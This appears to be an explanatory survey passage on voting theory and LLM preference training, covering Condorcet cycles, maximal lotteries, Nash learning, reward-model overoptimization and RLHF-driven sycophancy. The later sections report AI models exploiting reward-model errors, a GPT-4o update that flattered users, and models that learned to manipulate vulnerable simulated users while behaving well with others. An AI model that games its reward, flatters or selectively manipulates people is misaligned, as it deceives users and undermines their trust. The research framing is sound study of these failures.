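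For reward training, the threshold gives another reason to use pairwise comparisons, which lead to Borda scores. When annotators pick one favorite from a list of ten, the model can do well with answers that only a tenth of the annotators like. Annotators also have no reason to abandon unlikely winners, so the assumption of equal seriousness fits them better than it fits voters. But Cox's model has only two positions and leaves out decoys, which Borda rewards.

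### How often do majorities form cycles?

The usual starting point for estimating the chance of a cycle is the "impartial culture" assumption, under which each voter is equally likely to have any ranking. In a very large electorate, a candidate's margins against its different rivals then behave like normally distributed variables with a correlation of 1/3. The probability that some candidate beats all the others is

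P(K) = K · ∫ φ(z) · Φ(z/√2)^(K−1) dz

where K is the number of candidates, and φ and Φ are now the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. This gives the following chances that there is no Condorcet winner.

| Candidates | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Condorcet winner | 9% | 18% | 25% | 49% | 68% | 91% |

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, apply this kind of analysis to model answers. They prove that if there are no ties, a reward model can rank the majority's choice first in every pair exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. They also show that in any cycle, some three of the answers form a cycle themselves.

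Liu and colleagues then replace impartial culture with a more flexible assumption, the Luce model. Each answer has a weight, and an annotator builds a ranking from the top by drawing answers at random, in proportion to their weights. The weights must stay between two positive limits. With n answers and at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle is at least

1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the number of annotators and the limits on the weights. A cycle is therefore almost certain when there are enough answers. The chance of a Condorcet winner falls more slowly. With three annotators, it is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so four times as many answers cut it by about half. With an even number of annotators, it is roughly proportional to 1/n.

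Liu and colleagues conclude that reward-based training can't fully capture human preferences. Their theorem supports this for a small panel that ranks many answers, but not for the population the panel comes from. Under the Luce model, the share of people who prefer x to y is x's weight divided by the combined weight of x and y. This is the Bradley-Terry model, so the population's preferences have no cycles and a reward model can represent them perfectly. The panel's preferences have cycles because a few annotators often disagree with the population by chance.

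If 51 percent of people prefer x to y, a random panel of five will have a majority for y about 48 percent of the time, but a random sample of 100,000 almost never will. Impartial culture is unusual because every pair of candidates is evenly matched, so a larger electorate doesn't remove the cycles. Even a slight overall preference for one candidate in each pair makes the majority result predictable once enough people vote.

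Real data can contain far fewer cycles than random rankings would. In the four-answer tables that Chen and colleagues built from HelpSteer, about 2 percent had a cycle, compared with at least 18 percent under impartial culture. Liu and colleagues cite a real example of cyclic preferences that Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard reported in 2001.

A low rate of cycles is less reassuring when somebody can add options. A Condorcet winner on a ballot of five candidates has beaten only four rivals, and if voters disagree along several dimensions, some unlisted option would almost always beat it. In a large electorate with ideal points spread fairly symmetrically around a center, a winner near that center can lose only to options that are also near it, so new options change little. But when voters are dividing a fixed sum, a new proposal can take everything from one of them and still win.

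## Choosing by lottery: letting a rival generator test every answer

When every option loses to some other option, anyone who can propose the option that beats a rule's single winner can defeat it. A maximal lottery instead picks the winner at random, using a probability distribution over candidates that no other distribution beats on average in majority margins. Germain Kreweras described a version in 1965 that counts all majorities equally, whatever their size, which matches a contest between two parties that care only about winning. In 1984, Peter Fishburn developed the version that uses margins.

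### The margin game

Imagine that two players each name a candidate without seeing the other's choice. If they name x and y, the first player scores M(x,y) and the second loses the same amount. Either player may choose at random. If their probability distributions are p and q, the first player's average score is

Σ p(x) · q(y) · M(x,y)

A maximal lottery is a p for which this sum is at least zero for every q. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that at least one exists, and a computer can find one quickly by linear programming.

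Suppose A beats B by a margin of 0.2, B beats C by 0.4, and C beats A by 0.6. The lottery must not lose on average to an opponent who always names A, so what it loses when it draws B can't exceed what it wins when it draws C. The same test against an opponent who always names B, and against one who always names C, gives two more conditions.

- Against A: 0.2 · p(B) ≤ 0.6 · p(C)
- Against B: 0.4 · p(C) ≤ 0.2 · p(A)
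- Against C: 0.6 · p(A) ≤ 0.4 · p(B)

All three can hold only if each is an equality, which makes the lottery 1/3 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/6 for C. Each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin in the one contest it takes no part in. (Voters with consistent rankings couldn't produce these exact margins, because margins around a cycle of three can add up to at most 1, but halving all of them gives the same lottery.)

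If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets the whole lottery. With an odd number of voters, there is always exactly one maximal lottery.

### The only rule with two kinds of consistency

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) singles out maximal lotteries by two conditions. The first is composition consistency, from the section on exact copies, applied to probabilities instead of winners. The second is population consistency, which requires that if two separate groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group must choose it too. An organizer therefore can't merge two groups to overturn a result they agree on.

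Maximal lotteries are population-consistent. When two groups are combined, the new margins are a weighted average of the two groups' margins, so a lottery that doesn't lose on average in either group doesn't lose on average in the combined group.

Brandl and colleagues prove that no other rule meets both conditions, given a few technical requirements such as continuity. Borda is population-consistent, but its result can change when clones are added. Ranked Pairs, with one voter breaking ties, handles clones correctly but isn't population-consistent. Random dictatorship gives a set of clones the same total probability however many there are, but divides it among them by first-place votes, which violates composition consistency. Rules that name winners without giving them probabilities can't meet both conditions unless they leave too many ties.

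The original proof represented an electorate only by the fraction of voters with each ranking. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extend the proof to finite numbers of voters. They also show that the theorem needs an infinite supply of possible candidates, although each slate is finite. Although odd for elections, this assumption is natural when the candidates are texts.

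### What a newcomer can change

Suppose a slate has a maximal lottery p and somebody adds a candidate. If the new candidate doesn't beat p on average, p still passes every test in the definition and remains maximal. A generator can therefore displace p only by producing a candidate that beats it on average. For the same reason, p remains maximal if somebody withdraws a candidate that has no chance of winning under p.

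This rules out the decoys that worked against Borda. In the example with A, B and the clumsy copy B′, A is a Condorcet winner, so the lottery chooses it with probability 1 however often the policy writes B′. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*. If a variant does no better than the original against any opponent, adding it doesn't change the probabilities of the other candidates. A lottery could replace every draw of the variant with the original and do at least as well.

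The lottery also gives no probability to an option if the slate contains another option that every voter prefers. If the slate contained every whole-number division of the 100 points in the previous section, the proposer could keep at most 2 points, because every voter would prefer another division to one that left the proposer 3 or more, since those points could be used to give each voter one more.

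A candidate with some chance of winning can still change the result by leaving. If C withdraws from the cycle above, A's chance rises from 1/3 to 1. Someone who owns both A and C would gain, because their combined chance would rise from 1/2 to 1. Even without a common owner, C would do better by leaving if it placed no value on a win for B and valued a win for A at more than a quarter of its own.

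### An improvement that elects its rival

A generator can also change the lottery by improving one of the candidates. Suppose 1,000 voters choose between A and B, and someone adds A′, a revised version of A.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 495 | A′, A, B |
| 490 | B, A′, A |
| 15 | A, B, A′ |

Without A′, A beats B by 510 votes to 490, so the lottery always chooses A. When A′ is added, it beats A by 985 to 15, A still beats B, and B beats A′ by 505 to 495. As fractions of the 1,000 votes, these margins are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, so the lottery gives B 97 percent, A′ 2 percent and A 1 percent. Adding A′ shifts almost all of A's probability to B, even though nearly every voter prefers A′ to A. Ranked Pairs and Borda both elect A′.

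B gains because its probability of being chosen is proportional to the margin between A′ and A. Under random dictatorship, B would have a 49 percent chance with or without A′.

Only 15 voters, or 1.5 percent, rank B between the two versions. Halpern and colleagues noted this sensitivity to near-clones. As in the near-clone examples for other rules, it depends on a close contest, and here A leads B by 20 votes. If k of A's 510 supporters rank A, B, A′ and the rest rank A′ first, A′ leads B by 20 − 2k votes. With up to nine such voters, A′ beats both rivals and gets all the probability. With eleven, B's share jumps to about 98 percent.

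By continuity, the same protection applies to any slate with only one maximal lottery. As fewer voters separate A′ from A, the margins approach those of an exact clone. The limit of a sequence of maximal lotteries is maximal for the limiting margins. With an exact clone, every maximal lottery gives the other candidates their original probabilities. Their probabilities must therefore approach those values, and the combined share of A and A′ must approach A's original probability. How close A′ has to be depends on the electorate. If A and B are tied initially, there are many maximal lotteries and no such guarantee.

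### A rival that writes its own answers

Nobody can list every answer a language model might write, let alone collect votes on every pair of them. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos and colleagues instead have a second policy generate the opposing candidates.

Their method replaces the reward model with a preference model, which reads two answers together and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. Because it doesn't have to give each answer a single score, it can represent cycles. Let P(π≻π′) be the chance that people prefer an answer from policy π to one from a rival policy π′. Training looks for the π that does best against its most dangerous rival:

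max over π of min over π′ of P(π≻π′)

The solution is a Nash equilibrium. Without a KL penalty, it is also a maximal lottery over all the answers the policy could write, so no rival policy can win more than half of the comparisons against it on average.

In practice, both players pay a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, so the first player's payoff becomes

P(π≻π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π₀)

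This game has exactly one equilibrium. To find it, Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm called Nash-MD. Each round first mixes the current policy with the starting policy,

m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−sτ) · π₀(y)^(sτ)

where s is the step size, and then raises the probability of answers that tend to beat this mixture:

new π(y) ∝ m(y) · exp(s · P(y≻m))

This resembles repeated IPO, covered in the section on reward training, except that the opponents also come from the mixture. The pull toward the starting policy stops the cycling. In Condorcet's three-voter cycle, if the starting policy writes all three answers equally often, each round multiplies a small distance from that even mixture by about (1 − sτ) · √(1 + s²/108). With s = 1, the distance shrinks by about 10 percent per round when τ = 0.1, but grows by about 0.5 percent when τ = 0, so the policy spirals away from the equilibrium.

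Several later methods use self-play, in which a policy competes against answers from its current or earlier versions. Both players face the same choices, so one policy can play both parts. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), one such method, shows why an equilibrium is needed with an extreme case in which a always beats b, b always beats c, and c always beats a. A policy that gives only one of these answers loses every comparison to some rival, while an even mixture of the three wins half of its comparisons against any rival.

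An answer gets no lasting credit for beating weak answers, because a rival generator optimized to win won't produce them. The target also doesn't depend on how often each answer appeared in the comparison data. The policy has already competed against every new answer that a rival within reach could generate.

That guarantee depends on the preference model being right about pairs that no person has compared, including pairs with the strange answers a rival optimized to win might produce. It also depends on training against strong rivals. In self-play, an answer that would beat the policy's has no effect on training if the policy never samples it, but somebody may still write it later. The KL penalty also keeps the policy close to its starting point, so it may still lose to rivals that move further away.

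### How much usefulness gets lost

A policy that no rival beats may still be less useful than another policy, because votes don't fully reflect how much people care. Gölz and colleagues measure this loss. In their model, each user gets a utility u between 0 and 1 from each answer, and chooses x over y with probability σ(η · (u(x) − u(y))). Users have different utilities but the same steepness η. If people have a 1 percent chance of picking their least favorite answer over their favorite, η is about 4.6.

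A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. It is the worst-case ratio over all possible populations, assuming unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means users might get only half the average utility they could have had.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
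|---|---|---|
| Maximal lotteries, Nash learning | (1/2 + o(1)) · η | (1/2 + o(1)) · η |
| Borda, RLHF | between (1 − o(1)) · η and O(η²) | at least e^(Ω(η)), and unbounded if the answers in a pair are correlated |

Here o(1) is a term that vanishes as η grows, O(η²) means at most a constant times η², and e^(Ω(η)) means exponential growth or faster. The exact figure for maximal lotteries is

D = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

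which is about 2.34 when η is 4.6. Borda's upper bound without a KL limit is the square of D, or about 5.5.

No method can guarantee less than D if each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers. For example, let η be 4.6, and suppose about 2.3 percent of users get utility 1 from answer a and nothing from any other, while the rest get nothing from a and 0.01 from every other answer. The first group chooses a almost every time and the second leans slightly against it, so every comparison comes out even overall. The votes therefore don't reveal that a has 2.34 times the average utility of any other answer.

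The proof that maximal lotteries achieve D takes one main step. Write U(x) for the average utility of x. Gölz and colleagues replace the curved logistic function with straight lines, which gives

p(x≻y) − 1/2 ≤ η · (U(x)/4 − ℓ · U(y)), where ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η

The same inequality holds for policies. If x is a Nash policy and y is the permitted policy with the highest average utility, then x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, so the left-hand side is at least zero. The average utility of y is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) = D times that of x. Borda compares both answers with an average opponent instead of with each other, so its proof has to go through that opponent, and the factor D appears twice.

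### Why sampling hurts one method and not the other

The exponential loss under RLHF occurs because the answers in the comparison data don't match the answers the policy can realistically give. The following example adapts one from Gölz and colleagues, again with η = 4.6.

| Answer | Utility for 96% of users | Utility for 4% of users | Average utility | Wins against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 4.4% |
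| b | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | – |

In a direct comparison, a beats b 69 percent of the time. But if 99 percent of the sampled answers are c, nearly all the evidence about a and b comes from comparing each with c. b does slightly better than a in those comparisons because its few supporters feel strongly, so the reward model scores b above a.

That would be harmless if the policy could switch to c, which also has the highest reward. But suppose the starting policy writes a and b equally often and almost never writes c. A KL limit of log 2 lets it move entirely to a or to b, but not far toward c. RLHF therefore shifts almost all probability to b, although a is nearly five times as useful on average. In similar examples, the gap grows exponentially with η.

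Nash learning picks a, because a rival generator under the same KL limit can also write a, which beats b. It uses each pair's win rate separately, so 99 comparisons with c can't outweigh one direct comparison between a and b. How often a pair is sampled doesn't affect the result when data is unlimited, but it still matters when data is limited, and the error bound for Nash learning gets worse as the rarest answers become rarer.

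Correlated pairs can make RLHF's loss unbounded. They are also a risk for Chatbot Arena, which, as Gölz and colleagues point out, shows new and highly ranked models more often.

A follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, makes the case against RLHF look weaker. It analyzes RLHF with a cap on rewards. In a typical range of KL penalties, the distortion is roughly proportional to η · B, where B is a limit on the difference between the log-probabilities that the comparison data and the reference policy give any answer. If the two distributions match, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. According to the paper's summary for general readers, the loss is "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme".

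The example above, with c at 99 percent in the data and almost absent from the starting policy, is about as extreme as a mismatch can be. In a first round of training, developers usually sample from the starting policy, so there is little mismatch. The mismatch can grow if they keep using those comparisons while measuring the KL penalty from newer policies.

### When the mix of voters shifts

Distortion concerns average utility, so a method with a good score can still serve some group badly. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), Lanctot and colleagues suggested using maximal lotteries to compare AI agents. Khalaf and colleagues show that the resulting lottery can depend heavily on who votes.

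In their example, English-speaking users prefer Model 1 to Models 2 and 3, and Model 2 to Model 3, each by 80 to 20. Spanish-speaking users agree except that they prefer Model 3 to Model 1 by 80 to 20, which creates a cycle. If 51 percent of votes come from English speakers, Model 1 narrowly beats Model 3 overall and the lottery always chooses it. If the share falls to 49 percent, the lottery chooses Models 1 and 3 with probability of about 49.5 percent each.

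Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which maximizes its worst result across all groups and rivals. In this example, it picks Model 1 with probability 2/3 and Model 2 with probability 1/3. It wins at least 40 percent of comparisons in both groups, whereas Model 1 alone wins 20 percent against Model 3 among Spanish speakers. However, the robust lottery loses to Model 1 by 60 to 40 in both groups.

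They also divided real Arena votes into four groups by the language of the prompt. The ordinary maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust one spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4, which raised its lowest win rate across the groups. A developer using this method has to decide which groups count, and a different division could produce a different lottery.

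### When the preference model contradicts itself

In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask how far the game's payoffs can differ from the true win rates before the equilibrium goes wrong. They replace p(x≻y) with Ψ(p(x≻y)), where Ψ can represent a deliberate choice of payoff or errors in a preference model.

If there is a Condorcet winner, very little can go wrong. Training still finds it as long as Ψ never drops below Ψ(1/2) for win rates above a half and always stays below it for win rates under a half. Without a Condorcet winner, a sensible policy should at least stay inside the top cycle, also called the Smith set. If Ψ is continuous at a half, this Smith consistency also requires

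Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2 · Ψ(1/2)

If the model predicts an even chance for identical answers, the predicted chances that x beats y and that y beats x must add up to 1. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use don't guarantee this.

A small error of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose three answers beat one another in a cycle, each by 80 to 20, and all three beat a fourth answer by 52 to 48. The preference model predicts the 52 to 48 contests correctly, but within the cycle it gives the winners 70 percent and the losers 20 percent, which adds up to only 90. An even mixture of the three good answers then appears to win about 47 percent of the time against itself, while the fourth answer appears to win 48 percent against that mixture. The equilibrium policy therefore always writes the fourth answer, even though that answer loses to each of the others. Developers can prevent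 this by running the model on both orders of each pair and combining the predictions so that they add up to 100 percent.

Preference matching is the idea that a policy should reproduce the diversity of people's preferences. If 60 percent of people prefer x to y, a matching policy would produce x 60 percent of the time, while a maximal lottery would always produce x. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff based on pairwise win rates can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches preferences in this way, even if those preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. This is a serious flaw if the goal is to represent minorities in proportion to their numbers, but it matters less if the goal is to give each user an answer they will probably like.

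Finding the equilibrium is harder in practice than in theory. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy in Nash-MD converges, so developers don't need to store and average all the earlier ones. But the proof applies to a policy stored as a table, with a separate probability for each answer. A neural network can't adjust each probability separately, and training estimates win rates from limited samples. A policy may then stop improving because its rival is weak, which can look the same as reaching an equilibrium.

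### Should chance decide?

Brandl and colleagues acknowledge that many people would consider choosing a president by lottery a failure of democracy. They reply that maximal lotteries use chance only when there is no Condorcet winner, while random dictatorship uses it in almost every election. In simulations with up to 30 candidates, maximal lotteries gave fewer than four candidates, on average, any chance of winning. In one common model with 15 voters, a Condorcet winner existed 98 percent of the time with three candidates, but only 59 percent of the time with 50. A generator that keeps adding options would therefore make lotteries more common.

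Brandl and colleagues find randomization easier to defend when a group makes the same kind of choice repeatedly, such as where to have lunch, because good and bad luck even out. A chatbot answers many people, so its mix of answers will be close to the lottery's probabilities. But someone who asks one medical question gets only one draw, and another person with the same question may get different advice. In the first example, the lottery chooses A a third of the time, even though people prefer C to A by 80 to 20.

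If a developer made the chatbot predictable by having it always give its most probable answer, the chatbot would lose the protection that randomness provides. It would always answer B, and a rival could beat it 60 to 40 by answering A.

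## Exploiting errors in the estimated preferences

Every voting rule discussed so far starts from people's preferences, but developers only have an estimate of them. Training favors the answers that the estimate overrates, an example of Goodhart's law. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the law's usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

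The law covers several problems that need different remedies. A search for high scores finds answers whose scores are too high by chance. It also finds unusual answers that few comparisons cover. Some answers win people's votes without serving their interests, so even a perfect record of the votes would be misleading.

### Selecting for luck

Suppose a policy writes 100 answers, and each answer's score is its true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5.

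The answer with that score is worth only about 1.8. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. In general, if an answer has score s,

E[quality | s] = s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Choosing by true quality would have given 2.5. Lucky entries on leaderboards benefit from the same effect.

In this example, more selection still improves quality, though it also widens the gap between score and quality. The best of 10,000 answers scores about 5.4 and is worth about 2.7. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that this kind of error, which they call "regressional", can't by itself explain why true quality sometimes declines as training continues.

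Some errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a reward model overrates every answer by the same amount, the order of the answers stays the same. Errors matter when the overrated answers are the ones that optimization favors.

### Rare answers with high scores

A reward model can be accurate about ordinary answers and still fail on rare ones. The following example is adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). Three answers have true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the starting policy produces them 49, 49 and 2 percent of the time. The reward gives 60 percent weight to true quality and 40 percent to a spurious feature that only the worst answer has, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The table applies the formula for the optimal policy from the first section. A smaller τ means a weaker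 KL penalty.

| Policy | Best answer | Middle answer | Worst answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| τ = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| τ = 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| τ = 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, training mostly replaces the middle answer with the best one, and quality rises. Then it replaces the best answer with the worst. A developer who tested the reward model on the starting policy's answers would have found it reliable, because it put 98 percent of them in the right order.

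*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this kind of error as "decision-dependent", because optimization changes which answers the reward model scores. Errors about the highest-scoring answers therefore matter most. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares a reward model that reverses the order of the best tenth of answers with one that reverses the order of the worst tenth. The first reversal leads a strong optimizer to choose the worst answer in the best tenth, while the second has little effect because the optimizer avoids those answers anyway.

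### When errors have heavy tails

The best-of-100 example assumed normally distributed errors, so extreme errors were very rare. They are more common when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty may offer no protection against an optimizer that exploits heavy-tailed errors.

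Suppose a policy raises its average reward about 10 points by occasionally giving an answer with an enormous reward. The table shows the KL divergence this requires when the starting policy's chance of giving an answer with reward above t is e^(−t), and when it is 1/t².

| How often the policy gives such an answer | Reward of the answer | KL with e^(−t) | KL with 1/t² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.08 |
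| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 0.00015 |

When the error has a heavy tail, the policy can get the same average reward with almost no KL divergence by producing rarer answers with more extreme errors. Nearly all its other answers stay the same, so true quality barely changes however high the average reward goes.

Kwa and colleagues find the same result without using KL divergence, when only answers that score above a threshold are kept. If error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the remaining answers falls back to the starting average as the threshold rises, because a very high score is almost always the result of one huge error. If error is independent but light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit.

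Tests of two open reward models found little sign of heavy tails. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the rewards from Starling 7B-alpha looked roughly normally distributed. Kwa and colleagues also searched for strings of text with unusually high rewards. Using the best string in 1 percent of answers would have required about 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

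These tests are encouraging, but they measured rewards, not errors, and the theorem about light tails assumes that error is independent of quality. In the three-answer example, no reward is extreme, but the worst answer has the largest error, and average quality still collapses. Developers can rule out the extreme version of the problem by capping rewards, but a cap would not have helped in this example.

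### Measuring over-optimization

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimization can go before it does harm. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the "gold" scores instead. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized answers against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

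Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score was approximately

- d · (α − β · d) for choosing the best of n answers
- d · (α − β · log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the reward model and its data. With best-of-n selection, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more data both helped, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave results little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but didn't over-optimize noticeably more.

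*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimization and similar methods, so leaving out the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem.

The same pattern appears in newer kinds of training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a medical model trained on scores from a rubric, a checklist for grading answers. The training score and the score on a separate test rose together until about step 240, when the test score peaked at 31.2 percent. The training score then rose to 72 percent while the test score fell, and the gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In a similar run on science questions, the test score fell 22 points from its peak.

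*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* summarizes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality could rise and then fall, but could also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

The most useful recent result relates the safe amount of optimization to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true quality is at most

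σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on data has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the policy can do no better than choose the best relevant one of those.

If p is 1, the gain is at most 3.9σ with a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ with a million, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by less than 40 percent. The larger dataset also justifies a KL budget of about 14.5 instead of 7.6. A budget below the justified value leaves some of the possible gain unused, and one above it adds risk without raising the limit.

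The model leaves out one of the main purposes of a reward model, which is to use some answers to learn about others. Even so, its square-root-of-logarithm formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and up to 300,000 comparisons. As in the earlier experiments, a model stood in for people, so neither set of results covers errors in human judgment.

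### Reversing a unanimous preference

A reward model can also make systematic errors even with unlimited comparison data. As noted earlier, a model that can't set each answer's score independently may even reverse a unanimous preference. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* for linear reward models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features.

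In a small example, four answers have two numerical features each. Of 100 annotators, 70 value an answer at the sum of its features, and 30 value it at the negative of its first feature. Each annotator compares every pair and always chooses the answer they value more. The last column gives the rewards from the best-fitting linear Bradley-Terry model, whose weights are about 0.048 and 0.009.

| Answer | Features | Value to 70 annotators | Value to 30 annotators | Fitted reward |
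|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 30 | 40 | −10 | 0.75 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1, 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.03 |
| D | −10, 0 | −10 | 10 | −0.48 |

All 100 annotators prefer C to B, but the model gives C the lower reward. The other five pairs split 70 to 30, and they involve large differences in the features, so they largely determine the weights. B beats D 70 to 30, and the two differ only in the first feature, which pushes that feature's weight up and C's reward down. C would rank above B only if the second feature's weight were more than half the first's. But increasing the second feature's weight would also raise A's reward, and the model already overestimates how often A beats D. Ranking B and C correctly would improve the fit only slightly, because their features are similar.

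In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) compare this to spending a limited budget. When annotators disagree, large differences in reward increase the loss whichever way they point, so the model mainly fits comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features. More flexible models don't necessarily fix the problem. They prove that it can also occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with one-hidden-layer neural networks of fixed width and bounded weights.

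Changing the comparison data can make a linear reward model respect every unanimous preference, including those about answers nobody compared. This happens if the differences between the compared answers' feature vectors point in all directions equally often and are all the same size. The model may still contradict majorities. A policy that writes its own candidates is unlikely to produce such balanced comparisons. If it writes many answers that differ in one feature, such as length, that feature gains more influence over the model's weights.

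Large groups of annotators are rarely unanimous, but Hollender and Kraiczy point out that the "voters" may instead be a few written principles. In that case, the failure could give an answer a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) measured the problem on the mini-jury data from the section on near-copies, using 2,000 machine-written statements and 768 features. A linear Bradley-Terry model reversed 2.2 percent of unanimous preferences and 22.7 percent of other majority preferences. A method that directly penalizes reversals cut these figures to 0.4 and 1.7 percent. Both models were tested on the comparisons used to fit them, so the results don't show how well either would judge new statements.

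### Rewarding agreement

More data and better models can't correct a mistaken vote. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains why reward training can increase sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong.

Consider a prompt that contains a false belief. Let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree with it, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(r/τ) among answers that agree and answers that correct the user. After training, the share that agree is

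p · m₁ / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀)

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. With a strong KL penalty, this depends on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. With a weak penalty, a few answers with very high rewards can determine the result. Suppose half the answers correct the user and all get a reward of 1. The other half agree with the user, and 90 percent of these get 0 while 10 percent get 3. Correction has the higher average reward, and at τ = 2 training cuts agreement from 50 to 45 percent. At τ = 0.5, training raises agreement to 85 percent.

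Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged an earlier answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't. On about 30 to 40 percent of questions, the answers that agreed had the higher average reward. When they selected the best of N answers, larger N increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

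The bias probably starts with the annotators. Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues' finding that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when annotators rate answers to their own prompts, because they may hold the mistaken belief themselves.

Chatbot ratings work this way, and they played a part in the best-known case. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to its GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It had become "excessively flattering to the point of unreliability", according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius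 Loops?* (2026).

OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Users' approval was a poor safeguard because the new training had aimed to increase it.

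Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is τ · log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the example with τ = 0.5, it is about 0.86. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a policy could also learn to exploit the detector's errors, such as by endorsing a belief by omission. The researchers have not tested how much usefulness their version preserves.

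### Finding the people who are easy to sway

A policy can also learn to treat different people differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

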